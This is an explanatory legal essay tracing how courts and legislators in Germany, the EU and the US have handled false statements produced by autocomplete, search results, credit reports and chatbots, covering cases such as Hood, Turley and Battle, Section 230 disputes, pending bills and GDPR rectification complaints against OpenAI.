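Litigation over Google's autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a user types, was an early sign of how courts might deal with words that software puts together. *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), a ruling by the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, concerned a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics and its founder, R.S. In May 2010 R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had nothing to do with either and that no search result connected him with them.

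The lower courts dismissed the claim because they thought users would understand the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, and either statement would be true. The BGH disagreed. It reasoned that Google selects the combinations people search for most often because they are likely to be useful, so users expect a real connection between the name and the added word. It therefore read the suggestion as stating that R.S. had something to do with fraud.

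The court treated the suggestion as Google's own content because Google's program had made the connection, and it denied Google the protection that hosts enjoy. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database, describes Google as a "creator of content". But the court did not make Google liable from the start. It considered the software a legitimate business and thought that checking every suggestion in advance would make the function impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Google's duty begins when it learns of a violation, so if the subject reports an unlawful suggestion, Google must prevent such violations in future. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Google had met that duty.

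This ruling is the closest of the older ones to a case about a chatbot's invented accusation. The statement did not have to appear on any website, and Google had no page to remove. The suggestion was easy to stop, however. It consisted of a name and one other word, and it no longer appeared after R.S. served an interim injunction on Google's German contact. A duty to prevent recurrence would be much harder to meet for a language model, because the model can reword the accusation.

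### The test of an obvious violation

The BGH (2018) was more lenient with ordinary search results, which are other people's content. The claimants, who worked in IT services, objected to links to pages that insulted them over their alleged role in an internet forum. They wanted Google to remove the links, install a filter against certain combinations of words, name the authors and pay compensation. Google had already removed several links at their request, and the court refused to order anything more.

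A host can forward a complaint to the user who posted the material and wait for an answer. A search engine usually has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages in its index, so it cannot find out who is right. The BGH reasoned that if courts demanded too much, a search engine would remove doubtful pages to avoid trouble, and lawful material would become practically impossible to find. Removing a link would also hide the entire page, even if only one sentence was unlawful.

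The court therefore held that a search engine must act only when a specific notice makes it aware of a violation that is obvious and recognizable at first glance. Its examples included child pornography, calls for violence against people, hate speech, a final judgment against the author, and obvious cases of mistaken identity.

The last example would help someone like the dentist whose namesake a disciplinary board had struck off, if she could document her identity. The test offers little to a firm whose customer accuses it of cheating, because an outsider cannot resolve such a dispute at first glance. LG München I declined to apply either BGH ruling to AI Overviews, partly because Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors.

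### *Google Spain* and proof of inaccuracy

In 2014, data-protection law gave individuals in Europe a second route to removal. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish citizen, had asked for the removal of two 1998 newspaper notices about the auction of his property to pay social-security debts. The notices were accurate, and the newspaper had printed them lawfully. Spain's data-protection authority rejected his complaint against the paper but upheld the one against Google.

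In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the authority. It held that a search engine is a controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, because it collects and arranges information about people for its own purposes. Someone searching for a person's name receives a profile that no single page provides. A person can therefore ask the search engine to delist a page, or stop showing it in results for their name, even if the page stays online. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which is greater if the person plays a role in public life.

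German courts gradually adapted to this. According to datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, the BGH ruled in July 2020 that a person who relies on data-protection law does not have to show an obvious violation. The search engine must instead balance the rights of everyone involved. The BGH's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2022) followed earlier rulings in holding that such a person can rely only on the General Data Protection Regulation and need not approach the publisher first. The claimant, who had murdered three people in 1988 and left prison in 2014, wanted Google to stop showing an accurate magazine article from the time of the crime when people searched for his name. The court held that he was entitled to this on the facts of the case. A company has no such right under the regulation and still has to meet the 2018 test.

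*TU and RE v Google* was the first Court of Justice judgment to set out what someone who disputes a page's accuracy has to prove, although Verfassungsblog's *The Right to be Forgotten in 2022* (2022) calls it an "incremental continuation" of the earlier case law. Two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticized the group's business model. They said the articles contained false claims, and Google replied that it did not know whether they did.

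According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a person who asks a search engine to delist a page must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need a judgment against the publisher. The search engine must consider that evidence but does not have to investigate the facts itself. If the evidence is sufficient, it must delist the page, and freedom of expression cannot justify keeping it. If the inaccuracy is not obvious from the evidence, the search engine may refuse, and the person can take the matter to a data-protection authority or a court.

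The court also required search engines that have been told about pending proceedings over a page's accuracy to warn users about them. This warning resembles the asterisk Pasquale had proposed fifteen years earlier, except that someone must first start proceedings.

When the case returned to Germany, the BGH decided in May 2023 that the managers had not shown the articles to be manifestly inaccurate. But it ordered Google to remove thumbnail photographs of the managers, which had appeared in the results without the context of the articles.

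The standard is easier to meet for some false accusations than for others. A man whom a web page calls a convicted fraudster can send an extract from his criminal record, but he will struggle to disprove a statement that "questions have arisen" about his business. When a model invents a claim, the subject of the claim cannot prove that no source exists, but the AI company can search its retrieval logs and the web for one. The Court of Justice excused search engines from investigating the facts when others had made the statement, but that reasoning is much less persuasive when the company's own system made it.

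### The credit-report dispute

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 provides one example of a duty to investigate. American credit-reporting agencies such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep files on how people pay their debts and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. Most of the information comes from banks and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers. Anyone who finds an error in their file can dispute it for free.

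1. The consumer tells the agency which entry is wrong or incomplete. The agency may reject a frivolous dispute, or one with too little information, but it must give its reasons within five business days.
2. The agency has five business days from receiving the dispute to send it to the furnisher, together with all relevant information from the consumer.
3. The furnisher investigates and reports back. If the entry is wrong, it must also correct the information it gave to other nationwide agencies.
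4. The agency must finish within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime. It has to correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate or incomplete or that it cannot verify.
5. The agency sends the consumer the result and, if it has changed the file, a new report. It may restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must tell the consumer that it has done so.
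6. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file, and later reports must include it or summarize it. If the agency has deleted an entry or added a statement, the consumer can ask it to inform recent recipients, going back two years for employers and six months for others.

The procedure covers most of what a misdescribed person might want, including a reply and a message to past readers. Consumers can also sue for damages if an agency negligently fails to investigate. In return, the act largely protects agencies from defamation claims unless they acted with malice.

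The Federal Trade Commission (2012) tested the system in a study for Congress by having 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found errors that could have affected their credit. Roughly four in five of those who filed disputes got at least one change, and the credit scores of 13% of all participants changed. In 2015 the commission followed up with 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Thirty-seven now accepted that the entries were correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some were wrong, and half of them planned to give up their disputes.

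Investigations of disputed credit information were often superficial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2012 that the three large credit reporting agencies passed about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the information, mostly as short codes, and did not normally forward the documents that consumers had sent. A company that only compared the dispute with its own mistaken records could verify the wrong information as correct.

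The act also requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy before anyone complains. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned alerts that the company produced by comparing only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing one. The class had 8,185 members, but the Supreme Court allowed damages over the alerts only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party. They could identify themselves because TransUnion had recorded who received the reports.

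Deleting unverifiable entries would be the easiest of the six steps to apply to a language model. No furnisher could confirm an invented conviction, so the credit-reporting rule would require its deletion. The rule would work less well for true allegations with weak documentation. A report of harassment that rests on two anonymous witnesses may be accurate and important, but an AI company could not verify it within 30 days.

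### False notices and forged orders

Services cannot investigate every removal request, so they rely on signs that a request is genuine, such as a copyright claim or a judge's signature. People who want to hide true information have faked both. The number of refused requests is a poor measure of how often this happens, because many weak requests are made in good faith.

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019) counted 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked Google to delist since *Google Spain*. Google delisted about 45% and refused the rest. The thousand most active requesters, who included reputation-management firms and law firms, made 16% of the requests. Neither the refusal rate nor the share of requests from these requesters measures abuse. A refused request may come from someone with an honest but weaker claim to privacy, and a successful one may lawfully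 hide accurate information, as in the case of the convicted murderer.

Copyright notices are better documented, because Google and other companies send copies to Lumen, a public database at Harvard. Section 230 does not protect services from intellectual property claims, but a 1998 law gives them immunity from copyright claims if they quickly remove material after a notice. Copyright is therefore the strongest legal tool for someone who wants a page removed. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample drawn from 108 million requests in the database. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work it supposedly infringed, and another 28% raised serious questions about their validity. Most of these notices came from automated systems, so the figures reflect carelessness more than deceit.

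Lumen's records have also exposed deliberate fraud. In 2022 its researcher Shreya Tewari described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use the same method. Someone copied a critical news article onto a new website, backdated the copy and then told Google that the original infringed copyright. Many of the targets were reports about crime or corruption. Google had no quick way to establish which version came first, and the journalist might not notice that the article had disappeared from the results.

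Under Section 230, Google does not have to obey a court order against the author of a defamatory page, but it has often removed results voluntarily when somebody presents one. People also exploited this policy, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has documented. Writing in the *Washington Post* in 2016, he and Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, described about 25 suspicious lawsuits. In each, the supposed author of a critical post had quickly agreed to a court order. Fifteen of the case files gave an address for the defendant, and a private investigator could not find any of those defendants there.

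Volokh's *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021) describes further methods. Some people forged court orders. Others sued over a reader's comment beneath a news article, then used the order to ask Google to hide the entire article. One of the forgers, the New York jeweller Michael Arnstein, had won a genuine order against a former contractor. When new criticism appeared, he copied the judge's signature onto forged orders because it was cheaper than going back to court. He received a nine-month prison sentence in 2018. Google could have detected such forgeries by looking up the case number, but not the lawsuits with invented defendants, because real judges had signed those orders.

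The credit-reporting system attracts false disputes too, since credit-repair firms charge people to get bad entries removed. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission sued one of them, Turbo Solutions, alleging that it had filed fake identity-theft reports for its customers. The credit-reporting agencies' precautions against such firms also affected honest consumers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in January 2022 that the three large agencies had stopped giving full answers to complaints when they suspected a third party was involved. Among the complaints the bureau examined, the share in which the agencies reported granting relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to below 2% in 2021.

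## From 2023: the first false accusations and the dispute over Section 230

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months people were complaining about accusations in its output that did not appear on any web page. They therefore could not ask a search engine to remove a link or a credit-reporting agency to delete an entry. One of the first people to complain had trouble finding out where to send the complaint.

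### Hood, Turley and Battle

Members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT was describing him as a criminal. In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. ChatGPT described him as having been convicted of the bribery and having spent 30 months in jail. Hood told The Courier, a Ballarat newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of which were entirely correct.

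In March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the letter that begins a defamation claim in Australia. He said he might sue if the company did not correct the claims, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). By his account, OpenAI ignored the letter until it had received several reminders, then replied aggressively and pointed to a small disclaimer on its website. Meanwhile he told his story to the press. A newer version of ChatGPT began to describe him correctly as the whistleblower, while the older version returned an error message when users asked about his past.

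Hood got a correction, but no money or admission of responsibility. He dropped the claim in early 2024 because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the correction had reduced the damages he could expect. Browning (2026) points out in *Libel by Chatbot?* that Hood would also have had to prove how many people had seen the accusation.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned from another law professor that ChatGPT had accused him of harassing students on a trip to Alaska. The other professor had asked it about sexual harassment by academics, and its answer cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article. Browning recounts that there was no such trip or article, and that Turley had never taught at Georgetown, where ChatGPT placed him. Turley did not sue but published a denial in *USA Today*, an option that few people have.

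Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran who teaches and writes about aviation, sued Microsoft over a short biography shown by its search engine, Bing. The biography began with his real degrees and company, then said, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban, and the biography linked to his Wikipedia page. Bing had joined accurate statements about two men with the word "however", so they read as a description of one person.

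Battle sued Microsoft for libel in a federal court in Maryland in July 2023. In 2024 the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's user agreement, so the court did not rule on liability. People may accept similar terms when they use a chatbot to check how it describes them to others.

### Volokh's case for liability

Eugene Volokh, the professor whose question had produced the accusation against Turley, had already exposed fraud in removal requests to Google. He told the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that he had started to wonder about the legal consequences in March 2023, after asking ChatGPT about a public figure he calls R.R. ChatGPT generated a statement that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, along with an invented Reuters quotation to support it. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) sets out how American defamation law might apply to such answers.

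American courts ask whether a statement would reasonably appear to state or imply an objective fact. This test depends on how readers understand the words, not on how the software chose them, which weakens a company's possible defense that a model only predicts words and therefore asserts nothing. Browning, largely following Volokh, notes that AI companies advertise their models' high scores on bar exams. Such advertising makes it difficult to argue that nobody should take the models' answers as factual. An invented quotation with a named source also looks more like a report than a guess.

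Most chatbots carry a warning that they can make mistakes. In the blog version of *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argued that such a warning cannot waive the rights of the person described, who never agreed to it. Admitting doubt does not normally protect a speaker either. Someone can commit libel by writing that a named woman has an embezzlement conviction, even if they add that their memory may be wrong, or by passing on a rumour and labelling it as one. There are narrow exceptions, for example when a person warns a friend or reports serious charges by a prominent organization against a public figure. Labelling a statement as "fiction" or "parody" might also protect the speaker, but companies do not sell chatbots as sources of fiction about real people.

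This argument is persuasive for the usual warning, which appears under every answer, true or false, and so doesn't help readers tell them apart. It is less conclusive when a particular reader had reasons to disbelieve a specific answer, an issue that arose in Walters' suit against OpenAI.

Even if the answer is a factual assertion, the claimant must show fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person generally needs to prove only negligence. Nobody designing a model knows what it will later invent about R.R., so actual malice at the design stage seems impossible to prove.

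Volokh explained in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that a complaint changes this. If R.R. tells the company that the quotation is fake and that there was no prosecution, an employee can check both points with a few searches. If the company then lets its program keep making the claim, it is spreading a statement that it knows, or strongly suspects, is false.

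Volokh suggested an output filter that compares each answer with a table of assertions already reported as false. He did not expect the company to retrain the model. The filter would sometimes block harmless mentions of R.R. and sometimes miss a reworded accusation, so he would require only reasonable steps. A company that took them would not be liable for knowing falsehood even if the filter missed the accusation. He thought people who deliberately evaded the filter would do little harm, because they would already suspect the answer was unreliable.

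Volokh drew on two existing rules. First, when the subject of a story tells a reporter it is wrong, the reporter must look into the denial. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that contradicted its source. Second, distributors such as booksellers are liable only for defamation they know about. The comparison with reporters is imperfect, since an AI company could face far more denials than a newspaper. To limit that burden, Volokh would not make the company investigate who is right when its model accurately reports a disputed accusation from a credible source.

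Hood's case suggests that at least crude blocking was feasible as early as 2023. But Volokh's proposal relies on a duty that begins with a complaint, and Chief Judge Wilkinson refused to impose such a duty on AOL in *Zeran*. The proposal therefore works only if Section 230 does not cover what a model writes.

### What "another" provider means

Section 230 covers only "information provided by another information content provider". Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) lists three conditions that courts commonly apply. The defendant must run an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from someone else. Disputes about chatbots mostly concern the last condition.

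A company that creates or develops information even "in part" is a content provider, so the same text can have several providers. An AI company claiming immunity therefore has to show both that others wrote the training data and that it did not become a provider itself. But if "in part" were read literally, a website would lose its immunity whenever it shortened a post or corrected the spelling.

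Courts avoid that result by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a roommate-matching website made users choose their sex, sexual orientation and family status from menus, which allegedly violated housing law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, denied the site immunity for those answers but granted it for comments that users wrote in a blank text box.

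The test gives websites broad protection. In 2014 another appeals court overturned a jury's award to Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader, against the operator of a gossip site. He had selected the posts about her and added his own comments, but he had not contributed to the defamatory statements in the posts.

A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word has a good claim to immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a legal digest showed the words "indecency with a child" right beside a man's name because the digest listed his unrelated case after a criminal one. The court held that Google was immune because it had only reproduced existing text. The crucial difference in Battle's otherwise similar case is that Bing's software wrote a new sentence connecting the two men, while Google had only trimmed a passage. *O'Kroley* does not support immunity for a fake quotation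 either, because the chatbot wrote the words even though it attributed them to someone else.

Summaries are harder to classify because the falsehood can come from the source or from the model. In *Roommates.com*, the court said that a website could edit users' messages for length or obscenity without losing immunity. But if a user wrote that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the site deleted the word "not", the site would be responsible for the libel. A model that reports an acquittal as a conviction reverses the meaning of its source in the same way.

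If the model accurately paraphrases a false source, the company may still be immune. Volokh accepts this exception, which comes from the law professor Derek Bambauer, in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. Many summaries will fall between accurate paraphrase and invention. Suppose a customer writes that a builder kept a deposit, and an AI Overview says that customers accuse the builder of fraud. The complaint came from the customer, but the model added the plural and the word "fraud", and a court would have to decide how much of the harm those additions caused.

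When a chatbot invents a statement, no other provider supplied it. Daily Journal argues that Section 230 immunity should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. A plaintiff can search the web for an earlier source, but not the company's training data. Since Section 230 is a defence, it seems fairer to make the company produce the source it relies on.

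If a user tells a chatbot to write a letter accusing a neighbour of poisoning cats, the accusation comes from the user. The company then has a much stronger case under Section 230 than if the user had only asked who the neighbour is.

### The arguments over immunity

The lawyer Jess Miers made the main early case for immunity in Techdirt. She argued that Section 230 has long covered software that selects and augments other people's content, and that everything a chatbot writes depends on such content because it responds to users' requests with patterns learned from text that others published. On this view, ChatGPT is a more elaborate version of the search previews and suggestions that courts already protect.

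Volokh replied that every writer uses words that appeared somewhere before. Section 230 protects a blogger who copies a defamatory post, but not one who assembles single words from a hundred pages into a new accusation, and Volokh saw no reason to treat a program's owner differently. He also pointed out that someone defamed in a blog post can at least sue the blogger, while the victim of an accusation invented by a model would have nobody to sue if the company were immune. This seems the stronger argument, because it explains why Congress could protect AOL and still leave victims a legal claim, however hard it was for Zeran to find the anonymous author.

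Another argument for immunity is that an answer can be a valuable first step in research even if it contains errors. In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh called this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. It may be a reason for Congress to create a new immunity, but it does not show that somebody else provided the information.

In February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI output such as poetry and polemics, because generating it goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He was speaking at the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. The remark is not a precedent, and the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. Companies could also use his wording to argue that Section 230 protects AI summaries, because a summary could count as digesting.

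Both of the law's drafters oppose immunity for chatbots. Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator, said in 2023 that the law was about hosting and organizing users' speech and did not shield companies from the consequences of their own products. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, agrees that the law does not protect chatbots. Legislators' statements decades later carry little weight in court, where the statute's text matters more, but here the text supports the drafters.

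Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotations or snippets, but that chatbots generate new text, which looks "far more like authored speech". Immunity may also vary within a single service. On the social network X, for instance, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether somebody else's post is true. Lawfare notes that the platform hosts the post but produces the answer itself, so it could be immune for the post and liable for the answer.

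### Rulings in 2026

*Bouck v. Meta* tested these arguments. Investors lost money on a Chinese stock after seeing scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the advertisements' text and images. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but said "that language is still the creation of Meta".

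On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the immunity does not cover anything new that a model writes. But in June the judge held that federal securities law barred the investors' claims because they blamed Meta's own false statements.

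The decision is a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations, and it did not concern defamation. It is still bad news for AI companies, because the scammers in *Bouck* had told the tool what to promote, and the company contributes more of the content when its model invents a conviction in response to a neutral question.

The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson describes judges as more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity in AI cases, at least at an early stage (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a libel suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

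In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. The ruling made the immunity less valuable even where it applies. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before a higher court considers whether they are immune. In a post in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, Mike Masnick argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. An AI company with a plausible but uncertain defence now has more reason to settle, or to correct an answer before anyone sues.

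If a company loses Section 230 protection, claimants must still prove fault and harm to hold it liable. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects the First Amendment to become the more important defence.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity from claims involving a service's use of generative AI. The bill would have gone further than Volokh's reading, because a company could have lost its protection even for an accurate summary. Fortune reported that Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

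Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin took a different approach in September 2025 with the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm from careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or dangerous defects. Its definition of harm expressly includes "financial or reputational injury". A claimant alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, such as a model that declined more questions about obscure people. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm. Developers could not use their terms of service to block claims, a rule that might have helped Battle.

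The bill is less helpful to organizations. It defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but the clause that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A small firm that a chatbot accused of fraud might have to persuade an attorney general to act for it.

The bill would also impose strict liability for some defects, meaning liability without carelessness. The sponsors say their approach works "without implicating expressive speech", but chatbots usually harm reputations through their words. Courts would probably insist on the fault requirements that the First Amendment imposes in defamation cases. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the bill-tracking website PolicyRisk.

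Other legislators want to repeal Section 230 altogether. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has ten sponsors from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin. It would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law, according to Durbin's office in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). In June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* listed no action on the bill beyond its introduction and referral to the Commerce Committee in December 2025. When a Medill News Service reporter asked Blumenthal, one of the sponsors, about the bill's chances in committee, he talked about a different bill.

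Representative Harriet Hageman's bill in the House is more abrupt and would end Section 230's effect after 31 December 2026, as Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* reports. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Volokh is right about the present law, repeal would change little for accusations that a model invents. It would matter more for quotations and faithful summaries, and for every forum and review site that a model draws on.

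Some proposals could instead take remedies away. Defamation is state law, and federal legislation can preempt (override) state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable systems. The exception would probably have covered defamation law. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal framework to preempt state AI laws. Whether libel claims survived under such a framework would depend on the wording of any exception for general laws. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states offer stronger protection.

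Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 3 August, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act gives platforms 48 hours after a notice to remove intimate images published without consent, and does not deal with false statements of fact. Bills that fail to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that general legal rules adapt to new technology better than special statutes do, and that large companies tend to shape such statutes in their own favour.

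### Would companies hide the truth?

The most serious objection to liability is that it could make true information harder to find. Volokh takes this objection seriously in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, though he favours some liability. Juries may misjudge technical evidence, and a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, so companies may restrict answers that name real people, including accurate ones. A reporter can take extra care over a private person and write more freely about a politician, but a model may not reliably distinguish the two, so its answers about politicians could become vaguer too. Liability could also favour large companies, which can pay lawyers and insurers, over new competitors, which may be unable to get insurance at all.

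When the older version of ChatGPT returned an error instead of discussing Hood's past, users no longer saw the false claim that he was a criminal, but they also no longer learned that he had exposed the bribery. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write Turley's name. No court had ordered either measure. Such blocks are harder to challenge than the removal of a web page, because the page's author may notice and complain, while a reader who gets a bland answer about a candidate for office has no way of knowing what is missing.

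Yet companies can often reduce false statements without losing many true ones. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, the model that declined to answer more often gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones. Those questions did not ask about crimes, and a company facing the threat of lawsuits might make its model more cautious with accusations. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a company must choose between a model that invents convictions and one that refuses to discuss people.

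The risk depends on which statements a company can be liable for. If it had to withdraw anything that its subject disputed, a corrupt official could send a denial and expect well-sourced reporting to disappear from the model's answers, as Wilkinson predicted for message boards. Volokh's rule avoids most of this risk because it covers claims without a source and exempts accurate reports of credible accusations. It could still suppress some true statements, such as an old conviction that appeared only in a local paper's print archive, but the company could restore the statement if someone produced the article.

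The James Madison Institute (2025) proposes a narrower rule. An AI company would count as a content provider under Section 230 only if the claimant met a list of conditions, including actual harm and the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after adequate notice. Companies would have less reason to censor in advance, but the first victims of an invented accusation would go uncompensated, because someone who loses a job over a single answer usually has no chance to complain before the damage is done.

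## 2023 to 2026: data-protection complaints and the right to rectification

In Europe, individuals can demand that a company correct inaccurate personal data about them. To use this right to rectification, they don't have to prove fault or damage, or show that anyone else has read the false statement. The request is free, and the company must answer it by a deadline. An American plaintiff, by contrast, has to show who composed a false statement and what the company knew about it. People began sending rectification requests to OpenAI in 2023. The best-documented complaint was still pending in November 2026, and European regulators have not settled whether blocking a false answer counts as correcting it.

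### The rules in the order a complainant meets them

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, whether true or false. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep such data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Whether data is accurate depends on the purpose of the processing. In 2017, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a candidate's wrong answers in an exam are not inaccurate data, because the purpose of the script is to record what the candidate knew. An AI company can use the same reasoning to argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, not to keep records about people.

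Article 5 binds the controller whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 also gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data rectified without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary with a statement of their own.

Article 12 gives the controller one month to report what it has done about a request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. It can ask for further proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. It can charge a fee or refuse only if it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A controller that takes no action must, within the month, give the person its reasons and tell them they can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court.

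Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can have the controller restrict them while it checks, which means it may store the data but, with few exceptions, not use them. Article 17 gives a right to erasure only on listed grounds, including unlawful processing and a successful objection. Under Article 19, a controller that has rectified, erased or restricted data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. For a chatbot, this would mean notifying the users who received the false answer.

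The right to erasure does not apply where freedom of expression and information makes the processing necessary. Article 16, the right to rectification, contains no such exception, but Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with free expression and to exempt journalism, scholarship, art and literature where necessary. An AI company would struggle to claim the exemption for journalism, because the Court of Justice said in *Google Spain* that a search engine's processing did not appear to be journalistic. Free expression carries little weight once a person has shown that a statement is plainly false, as the court held for search results in 2022, but old or disputed accusations are harder to judge.

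### Italy: the 2023 order and the annulled fine

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A leak of users' chat titles had prompted its inquiry, but it also objected that ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it offered on 11 April 2023 to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. One was that OpenAI provide an online tool through which people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. If correction was impossible with the technology of the time, OpenAI had to delete the data.

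OpenAI replied on 28 April that it was still researching rectification. In the meantime, people could write to a dedicated email address or use its form for objections and deletions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the authority let ChatGPT return. That November, OpenAI said that it first tries to correct the error, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). If that is not enough, it keeps the person's information out of the output altogether.

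In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaching several rules, including the accuracy principle. OpenAI answered that it warned users about errors, that no language model could be completely accurate, and that a November 2023 study had found fewer hallucinations in its models than in most competitors'. It also said that between ChatGPT's launch and March 2023 it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights. Brian Hood's lawyers wrote to the company that March, but they did so to announce a defamation claim under Australian law.

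One of OpenAI's precautions may have made its models more likely to invent claims about people. The company told the Garante that its models learned only from information that appeared repeatedly on the web, which reduced the use of ordinary people's data. This makes a model less likely to reveal a private address. But models tend to invent claims about people who rarely appear in their training text, so the measure does not protect an obscure person from a made-up biography unless the model also declines to answer.

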